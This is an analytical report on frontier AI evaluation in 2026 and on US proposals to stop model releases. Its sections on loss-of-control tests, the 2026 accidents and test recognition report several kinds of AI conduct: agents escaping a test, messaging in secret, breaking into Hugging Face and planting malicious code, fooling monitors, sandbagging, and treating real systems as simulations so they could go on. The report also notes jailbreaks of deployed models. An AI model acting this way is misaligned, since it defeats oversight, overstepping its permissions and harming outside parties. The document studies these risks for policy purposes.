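Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target given only a general goal. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach this level.

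Part of the evidence came from Irregular, a security company that tested Astra with 226 challenges on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them (38%). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws in a browser component. OpenAI thinks this score may be inflated, because the model could have read about the flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled and used a different one. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found two previously unknown flaws.

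The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) summarizes AISI's April report on the Anthropic model that had alarmed officials in Washington. Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles; no model had solved any at that level before April 2025. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reports that a month later, a newer version completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

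Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes and about 26% to 88% for 6. The intervals overlap so much that these attempts alone cannot establish that the newer version was better. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulated network, which is stronger evidence.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model with published weights, gives standard errors for its cyber scores:

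| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| Hacking puzzles | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |

If two scores have standard errors a and b, the standard error of their difference is √(a² + b²). On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 16.5 points with a standard error of about 1.6, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. On the puzzles, it trails by 4.9 points with a standard error of about 3.9, so that gap could easily be due to chance. A regulator that used only the puzzles might treat the two models alike, while one that used ExploitBench would worry much more about Mythos Preview.

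### Biological tests

To test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon, testers use harmless tasks that need similar skills, because having people make a real weapon would be unsafe.

In one of OpenAI's tests, the model must explain why a laboratory procedure went wrong. Scientists with PhDs wrote the 156 questions, based on procedures that they had used and that are not available online. The alarm threshold is 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts who took the test. Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after an adjustment for questions it refused to answer.

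OpenAI uses harder tests for its Critical level in biology, where the concern is that a model could help design something new. Astra scored below the alarm threshold on all four current tests. These are the best scores from either the ordinary model or, where OpenAI reported one, a "helpful-only" version it had trained not to refuse.

| What the model has to predict | Alarm threshold | Best score |
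|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus used in gene therapy assemble | 0.600 or higher | 0.528 |
| How mutations change the activity of a human protein | 0.60 or higher | 0.40 |
| Which mammals' cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.75 or higher | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as a bacterial virus evolves | 9.40 or lower | 12.58 |

OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary and set three of them partly by surveying 14 outside experts. Astra scores well below most of the thresholds, but nobody has established that a model scoring 0.59 on the protein test is safe or that one scoring 0.61 is dangerous.

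SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, also tested Astra before release. OpenAI gave SecureBio a pre-release version, a helpful-only version and two versions with safeguards, and switched off its safety filters for the capability tests. Astra scored 57.8% on one biology test, the highest SecureBio had seen, but on another it scored 61.6%, below GPT-5.6 Sol's 67.6%.

How alarming a result is also depends on whom the model would help. Anthropic has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. It judged that Mythos 5 had reached only the lower threshold, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

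### Loss-of-control tests

For loss of control, testers need to know whether a model could escape oversight and whether it tends to try.

OpenAI tested Astra's ability to deceive monitors by asking it to do an ordinary coding job while secretly carrying out sabotage, such as switching off monitoring. Other AI models acted as the monitors and looked for the sabotage. Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at deceiving monitors that saw only its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. It almost never deceived a sensitive monitor that could also see its actions. But OpenAI's everyday monitoring system sometimes failed to rank the sabotage as urgent enough to alert the security team.

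OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and counted how often they went beyond what they were allowed to do. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a rate of 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards and 0.0% for Astra. In a separate simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol.

No agreed threshold separates a safe result from an alarming one. A model that tries to evade monitors and can do so is dangerous, but one that never tries or always gets caught may be tolerable. An assessor would therefore have to report a model's ability to evade monitors together with its tendency to try.

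### Safeguards, security and the decision to release

The results of a safeguard test can depend on how the tester words the requests. CAISI sent 30 openly malicious cyber requests to GLM-5.2, which refused most of them even when CAISI added a publicly known jailbreak. CAISI then gave the model ten tasks that involved building attacks but did not mention a malicious purpose, and the model refused none of them. Even a perfect refusal record would offer limited protection if a model's weights are published, because users can train the refusals away.

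A security test checks whether someone could steal a model's weights. Anthropic proposed in June that developers should regularly hire people to try to break into their systems, both as insiders and as outsiders, and report the types of weakness found to the government. It would be alarming if a tester with an ordinary employee's access could copy the weights without anyone noticing. Researchers at RAND suggested five levels of protection in 2024, ranging from one that stops amateurs to one that can stop most attacks by the most capable states. A regulator could require a higher level for a more capable model.

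OpenAI reports that it encrypted saved copies of Astra and restricted who could use them. These precautions are sensible, but a list of them is weaker evidence of security than a failed attempt to bypass them.

Finally, someone has to judge the remaining risk, because no formula can calculate it from the scores. OpenAI released Astra even though the model had reached the Critical level for cyber, because the company considered its safeguards strong enough. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misbehaving models from "very low" to "low" after the summer's accidents, and still released Claude Fable 5.1. An assessor could defend either term, and a regulator can't tell from either one how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is.

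### The accidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of one of the company's cyber tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company had never meant to release. The agents were working on separate tasks and had no permission to communicate, but they began leaving one another messages on an internal server. They found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test.

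The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, counted about 1,200 agents using the unauthorized message board between July 7 and 13.

The test itself encouraged this behavior. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also run the test without the monitoring it used for many other activities. It later found that its newer monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

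People had missed earlier signs too. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The staff who handled a server failure in early July did not understand its significance, so they repaired the server and cybersecurity testing resumed. OpenAI discovered the wider problem on July 19.

Anthropic found four similar incidents in its own records. An outside company had built the tests, and a configuration error had connected them to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. The oldest incident was from January, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

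The British government's AISI also had an accident during testing. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber test across seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions aimed at real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

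Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. This figure is weak evidence about ordinary use, because AISI had switched off some safeguards and allowed internet access, and some agents used material that earlier agents had left.

Other companies have had accidents too. A configuration error at Irregular put OpenAI's agents online during another test, according to the News' *New report raises concerns over safeguards for advanced AI agents*. Meta has disclosed a break-in during its own testing. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, from testing and elsewhere, in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its limits and deceived someone.

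Testing is both informative and dangerous partly because testers take a very capable model, remove some of its safeguards and tell it to attack something. AISI now requires staff to justify giving a model internet access, and it is adding live monitoring and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. OpenAI expects staff to pause any activity that triggers one of its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A law that made testing compulsory would lead to more of these tests, so it should also set safety rules for the testers.

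### What a low score proves

Testers know a model can do a task if it succeeds without having memorized the answer. If it fails, better testers might still have got it to succeed. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation.

Small choices in how a test is run affect its result. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a special prompt from Z.ai, the model's developer. Without the prompt, the scores were 5% to 10% lower. AISI's estimates of cyber ability depend on how much text it lets a model produce, and an attacker with more money could let the model run for longer.

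Refusals can also hide an ability, because a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that cannot do it. For its capability tests, CAISI switched off the external filters on the American models but did not remove the refusals that developers had trained into them. Helpful-only versions solve much of this problem, but the extra training that produces them can change a model in other ways. Astra's helpful-only version did slightly worse than the ordinary one on OpenAI's protein test and slightly better on the coronavirus test.

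The model may also deliberately do badly. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test without getting caught, Astra could do so even when a monitor was looking specifically for that behavior. The results give no sign that Astra does this without being told to, but a regulator could not rule out deliberate failure just because a monitor had not noticed it.

### Models that recognize a test

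A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. Apollo Research found signs that Astra recognized a test in 41.1% of samples when the model was reasoning at length, according to Forkast.

Testers usually look for this awareness in the chain of thought, which is becoming less reliable evidence. OpenAI asked its models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In reasoning of similar length, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. A model with this much control over its reasoning might be able to leave out its suspicion that someone is testing it. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, but *GPT-6 Astra*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, calls the company's confidence on this point unjustified.

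The summer's accidents revealed the opposite problem, a model mistaking reality for a test. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems. When Anthropic later showed the same evidence to separate copies of the model without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. The company concluded that Mythos 5 had tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let it continue. When Anthropic made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

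This makes behavior in simulated tests hard to interpret. Anthropic recreated part of the accident and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had expressed a correct belief that some part of the situation was fake. A model that does harm only in simulations may be safe, or it may do the same harm in the real world if it convinces itself that it is in a simulation.

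The same reasoning can mislead monitors. One of Anthropic's monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the accident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the situation as unreal. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

### Short tests and changing models

Outside testers often have little time. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1. After the Hugging Face accident, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI for their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had defined the incident as lasting from July 7 to 13, which left out the warning signs in May and most of the later intrusion into its own network.

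A short test is likely to miss rare behavior. Suppose that a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 tasks, and that testers run 150 tasks. The chance that they see it at least once is

1 − 0.999^150 ≈ 0.14

or 14%. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, it will behave dangerously about 1,000 times a day. Testers can run many more tasks at once on more computers, but people or other models then have to examine the records. The runs in Anthropic's accidents each lasted between 10 and 34 hours. The company's first search of about 141,000 records missed a set of tests with internet access, and it later searched 481 million.

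Even a careful assessment soon goes out of date. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, models can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long after six months. The next models improved faster than this trend.

The product also changes after its release. Within four weeks of releasing Astra, OpenAI had expanded the safety document to include two related models and a set of always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works continuously has more opportunities to go wrong than a chatbot that answers one question at a time, even if both use the same model. To catch such changes, an assessor would need the right to test models after release, as CAISI's voluntary agreements already allow.

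### From a score to real harm

A high score does not prove that a model would cause much harm. Quinn points out in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* that AISI's tests could not establish whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Skeptics cited in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) noted that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos on a range of cyber tests, yet its release caused far less alarm.

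The gap is wider in biology. SecureBio gave one of Astra's answers full marks on a test of evading biosecurity screening, the first time it had done so for any model. SecureBio's experts then found that the answer might be unreliable and could not tell whether it would work in practice. A person would also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and the test does not measure whether they have these.

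Some tests have simpler faults. OpenAI retired one biology test partly because interim versions of Astra had inferred from a variable's name that each question had only one right answer.

Tests can also understate a danger, because a test that examines one agent at a time would miss abilities that appear only when agents cooperate. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents shared what they had learned and divided up the work. Before the summer, a tester might have overlooked this risk by assuming that a model working alone could not do much damage to a well-run company.

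### Use inside the company

An assessment before release would not have covered the model behind most of the Hugging Face accident, because OpenAI did not plan to release it. One of the four Anthropic incidents also involved a model that only Anthropic's staff could use.

Developers use new models internally before customers get them, often to write code and run experiments. An internal model may have fewer safeguards than a public one and better access to the company's computers. It could help an employee steal secrets, or sabotage the monitoring that later models will depend on. The company may have been running the model for months by the time of a release check.

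METR examined the internal agents of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. METR expected such deployments to become harder to shut down within months. It designed the exercise to be repeated at regular intervals instead of before each release. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it to the public.

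OpenAI now tests its most capable models for misbehavior before employees can use them widely. Anthropic's June proposal would require a risk report at least every six months, covering any internal model that is substantially riskier than the public ones. Six months is a long time at the current pace, since OpenAI's agents left their first message in May and broke into Hugging Face two months later, in July. A regular report would work better if developers also had to test a model before its first wide use inside the company.

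### False alarms and missed dangers

An unreliable test can still be worth having if the danger is large. Astra scored 23 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Irregular's tests, with a standard error of about 4 points. Both scores might be too low if the testers failed to draw out the models' full abilities, but that would be unlikely to hide a change that big. OpenAI identified Astra's cyber ability before release and strengthened its safeguards in response.

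Tests are worse at detecting subtle changes in behavior. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra training in respecting limits and one without. The version without it did slightly worse on safety tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it more useful. The company now thinks this was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behavior. Its checks before release did not show how serious the problem was.

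A regulator would need to know two error rates. The miss rate is the share of dangerous models that pass, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe models that fail. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 200 models are dangerous, the miss rate is 20% and the false-alarm rate is 10%. The test would then

- catch 8 dangerous models and miss 2;
- pass 171 safe models and raise a false alarm about 19.

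The test reduces the number of dangerous models that reach the public from 10 to 2, which may make it worthwhile. But only 8 of its 27 alarms (about 30%) are correct. If just one model in 200 were dangerous, about 96% of the alarms would be false. An alarm is a good reason to investigate a model further, but a weak reason on its own to ban it.

Nobody knows these rates for frontier models. To show with 95% confidence that a test misses fewer than 10% of dangerous models, testers would have to try it on 29 models already known to be dangerous and catch every one (0.9^29 is just under 0.05), but no such set of models exists.

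Developers could build a partial substitute by training models to misbehave and checking whether testers notice. Anthropic did something similar with a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had trained to cheat. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the company's ordinary models did. The test can therefore detect at least one kind of misbehaving model. A regulator could give outside testers a mixture of altered and ordinary models without telling them which was which, then measure how often they missed an altered model and how often they flagged an ordinary one, separately for cyber, biological and loss-of-control tests. Real dangers may be harder to spot than planted ones, so the measured miss rate would probably be too low.

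Until such figures exist, testers could at least report how much a clean result rules out. If a model behaves safely in all n independent runs, its true rate of dangerous behavior could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. With 150 runs, that upper limit is 2%, which would be far too high for a model that millions of people use.

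## Who may stop a release, and on what grounds

Safety tests can miss a dangerous model or flag a safe one, so it matters who may act on a bad result and how much proof they need. In June 2026 the Trump administration began stopping and delaying releases, although Congress had settled neither question.

### From the June order to the secret framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer can offer the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public may wait longer.

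The order's tests deal only with cyber risk. Developers also have to ask whether the order covers their models, which they could work out for themselves if it used a compute threshold.

A May draft had allowed 90 days of access, according to Tech Policy Press. Both versions ruled out mandatory licensing. King & Spalding noted that the White House also denied on social media that it was overseeing AI models, saying such oversight would chill free speech and innovation.

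Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, on June 9. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter barring all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

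At least three security reasons have emerged, and each suggests a different remedy:

- Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report, the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. That would be a reason to restrict certain foreign users.
- Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, which would be a reason to repair the safeguards. The company later traced this to a report by Amazon researchers.
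- An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within weeks. That would be a reason for a delay.

The same official said the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. If so, taking Fable 5 offline did little to protect anyone from that technique. The broader worry about Mythos 5 was reasonable, since the model broke into real systems during safety tests that year.

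The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively, according to DW. Anthropic said it had monitored for jailbreaks since the launch, so it is hard to tell how much this commitment changed. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune.

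OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on June 26, at the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company said such a process should not become the long-term default, according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026). On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration finished its voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen them. The framework does not cover models with published weights, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

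The nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for the framework under freedom of information law and then sued. On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it found, citing national security and other exemptions. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government's list of these records includes a seven-page framework dated July 31 and 28 messages to AI companies naming partners whom the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The messages date from June 25 to September 17, so officials were approving early users before and after they finished the framework.

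### Why critics call it licensing

The June order does not require anyone to apply for a licence, but critics argue that developers now have reason to expect an export control letter if they ignore a request to wait.

Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, argued on June 26 in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had confirmed his prediction that the voluntary program would become an involuntary approval system. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached much the same conclusion, but concedes that no single step created a licensing system and that another administration might have acted against Mythos too.

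Free-market critics dislike government control over releases in general. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a limited power to restrict models, but it objects to this president exercising such a power without rules. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, criticizes the June letter for having no agreed threshold and for coming after customers had started using the model.

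The administration could answer that a voluntary system needs some means of enforcement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the order would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. By the administration's account, Anthropic had just refused a request to pause. But a government that wants to fill such a gap can still publish its grounds for acting, even if it keeps the test questions secret.

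"De facto licensing" describes the pressure on developers fairly well, but it overstates how settled the system is, since an ordinary licence applicant knows the criteria and can appeal a refusal. In *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal site Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain's AISI, which helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

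On June 18 four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and who would decide when access could resume. Two of the four, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, introduced bills on July 23 that would write into law a power to stop models.

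### Four designs for a power to stop a model

| | Who stops the model | Grounds | Role of the courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 letter | Commerce Department | Possible use by foreign military intelligence | A company can sue, but export law limits review |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Review in the federal courts in Washington, D.C. |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Certain emergencies, including loss of control | Ordinary review of agency decisions, unless the bill changes it |
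| Senate talks | Commerce Department | An unsafe model, alongside a duty to take reasonable precautions | The company can challenge a block in federal court |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk | The judge decides first, without deference to Commerce |

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary could stop a developer from developing, releasing or internally using a model. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding.

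Every order would have to state its basis and what the developer must do to end it. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could also ask for a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Congress would receive a copy of each order.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would also require companies to be able to shut their models down. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers. A company without a working shutdown mechanism could owe up to $2 million a day, and one that defied a shutdown order up to $20 million a day.

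A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it could afford to defy a shutdown order and pay the fines for some time. The FRONTIER Act would cap fines at $10 million per violation per day, but it would also make willful violations a crime. The threat of prosecution would probably deter executives more than the fines.

### One disputed finding under each design

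Suppose a developer plans to launch a model in 14 days. An outside assessor reports a 60% chance that the model would give attackers substantial new help against hospital networks. The developer disagrees, saying that the testers used known flaws and that rival models can do the same.

Under the present system, no federal statute requires the assessor or the developer to report the finding, so officials may never hear about it, leaving the public exposed to the risk. If the NSA or the Commerce Department does hear about it, officials can ask the developer to wait. If the developer refuses, they might send an export control letter the same day, without publishing their evidence. If the finding is a false alarm, the developer and its customers are harmed by a restriction with no fixed end date.

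Under the FRONTIER Act, the assessor would have to refer the finding to the Secretary within 72 hours, but only if it concluded that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A 60% chance that the model would substantially help attackers is not the same as a 60% chance of catastrophe. A cautious assessor might refer the finding anyway, while one that wanted to keep the developer as a customer could call the problem serious but not imminent. Without a referral, the Secretary might not learn of the problem before launch.

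Suppose the assessor does refer it. Two weeks is probably long enough for the Secretary to give notice and let the developer add safeguards or limit the launch to vetted customers. If that fails and the Secretary issues a provisional order on day 10, it would expire on day 55, 41 days after the planned launch. A final order could then last until day 145. That would make the launch 131 days late, nearly as long as the 153 days between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. Unless the hearing or a court ended the order sooner, the developer would lose that time even if it eventually won.

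Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security might have no power to stop the release of a model that produced dangerous test results, because nobody would have lost control of it yet. CISA could write its rules to cover such results before launch, or limit them to emergencies already under way. If it chose the narrower rules, the launch would go ahead and the public would bear the risk until something went wrong.

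Under the Senate proposal, the Commerce Department would ask whether the developer had taken reasonable precautions. It could demand proof and send auditors during the two weeks, then block the model if the answers were inadequate. The developer could go to court. A test of reasonable precautions works better than a test of imminence when a finding is disputed, because the department could insist on a cheap safeguard without proving that a catastrophe was close. But "reasonable" is still undefined, so the developer would have trouble predicting the result.

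Under Anthropic's draft, the launch could go ahead unless Commerce persuaded a judge to stop it. The department would have to build its own case instead of relying on the assessor's, which could take up much of the two weeks. Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, so the court could act quickly once Commerce was ready. Evidence would be a bigger problem than timing. If two credible experts disagreed, a judge might well find that Commerce had not proved an imminent catastrophe, and the public would suffer the consequences if the judge was wrong.

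### How much proof to require

In an ordinary civil case, the side with the burden of proof must show that its claim is more likely than not to be true. That is a poor rule for deciding whether to delay a potentially dangerous product, because wrongly releasing it and wrongly delaying it may cause very different amounts of harm.

Let p be the probability that the danger is real. Let L be the loss from delaying a safe model, and H the expected harm from releasing a dangerous one. If a delay would prevent the harm, stopping the model is worthwhile when

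p × H > (1 − p) × L

which is the same as

p > L ÷ (L + H)

Suppose that delay costs users $20 million a day. Suppose also that, if the assessor is right, the model has a 10% chance of contributing to a $100 billion attack, so H is $10 billion. The probability needed to justify an order then depends on its length:

- for 10 days, 0.2 ÷ 10.2 ≈ 2%;
- for 45 days, 0.9 ÷ 10.9 ≈ 8%;
- for 135 days, 2.7 ÷ 12.7 ≈ 21%.

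The assessor's 60% is enough for all three. But suppose the developer is right that attackers could get nearly the same help from other models, so that 95% of the harm would happen anyway. H falls to $0.5 billion, and a 45-day order needs a probability of

0.9 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 64%

Now 60% is too low. It may therefore matter as much whether rival models can do the same thing as whether the finding is correct, and an official should have to answer both questions.

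These figures support the FRONTIER Act's two stages, in which a short order needs less evidence than a long one. But an official could misuse the calculation by inflating H, the estimated harm. With H at $1 trillion, a probability below 0.1% would justify a 45-day order, so almost any worrying test result would be enough. Someone independent therefore has to examine the official's estimate.

Judges reviewing an agency's decision usually ask whether it was reasonable, not whether they would have made it themselves. In 1983 the Supreme Court said judges should be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Since 2024 they have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, but they still give weight to its technical judgments. Commerce would probably win the hospital case under that approach if it explained its decision competently,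 but it could easily lose on the same evidence under Anthropic's draft, which rules out deference.

### Authority from Congress

A president cannot create a licensing system by executive order alone. According to an analysis in Just Security, courts would immediately have blocked a mandatory version of the June order because Trump cited no statute to support it.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, similarly conclude that approval regulation would require a new law from Congress. They point to the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic and political importance. Deciding which frontier models Americans may use would probably qualify. They reach this conclusion even though both favor restrictions on dangerous models and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,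 which advocates halting dangerous AI development.

The June letter relied on export control statutes instead. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that they apply. Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users from listed countries, but applied it to foreign nationals from every country. The law also treats some transfers inside the United States as exports, but only if they release controlled technology to a foreign person. Fable 5 users send questions and get answers without seeing the model's weights or code.

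Commerce could reply that a foreign company could train a copy of the model on enough of its answers, a process known as distillation. But the same rules do not treat sharing object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, as an export of this kind, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce had a stronger case against letting Anthropic's foreign employees handle the weights.

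Export law appeals to officials partly because it is fast. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on judicial review. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but it cannot make the usual argument that a decision was unreasonable. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the letter on June 23, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

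The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out some improvised uses of other powers, but it might not have prevented the June letter. Lutnick's stated reason for the letter was foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary could give the same reason.

### The pace of rule-making

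A statute can leave details to an agency, which then has to write them. The agency normally publishes a draft, takes public comments, responds to the important ones and defends the final rule in court. This often takes more than a year. Mark and Scher consider these procedures among the largest obstacles to approval regulation, because models may change faster than the rules.

The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write three sets of rules, including rules for licensing assessors. Even if the department met that deadline, Anthropic could have released another flagship model in the meantime. CISA would face a similar problem under the Kill Switch Act, made harder because its rules would also determine when the power applied.

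An order to a single company is much quicker, since it does not require a new rule. The FRONTIER Act itself defines imminent catastrophic risk, so the Secretary could probably issue an emergency order before finishing the other rules. Agencies can also skip the comment period when they have good cause, such as an emergency, though courts interpret good cause narrowly. Congress could put the grounds for stopping a model in the statute and let the agency choose the tests, which will need frequent changes.

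### Free speech and prior restraint

A rule that stops someone from speaking until an official agrees is a prior restraint, and US courts are usually hostile to such rules. It is unclear how far this protects AI models. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect both the training methods that engineers write and discuss and the text that people create with a model. They think model weights are less likely to be protected, because weights are instructions to a machine and nobody uses them to express ideas to other people.

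In the closest precedent, the government told Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for him, finding that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion and had too few safeguards. The court later withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case, and it never became binding. The panel had also limited its reasoning to source code, which people can read, but Mark and Scher compare model weights to object code, which is generally unreadable to people.

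If courts did protect models, an approval system could still survive. Mark and Scher identify four safeguards from earlier licensing cases: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify any refusal. The June letter lacked published standards, and the government did not have to prove anything before the shutdown. The FRONTIER Act comes close to meeting all four. One weakness is that the developer would have to ask for a hearing, whereas the Supreme Court's film censorship cases required the censor to go to court. Anthropic's draft handles this best because it requires the government to persuade a judge first.

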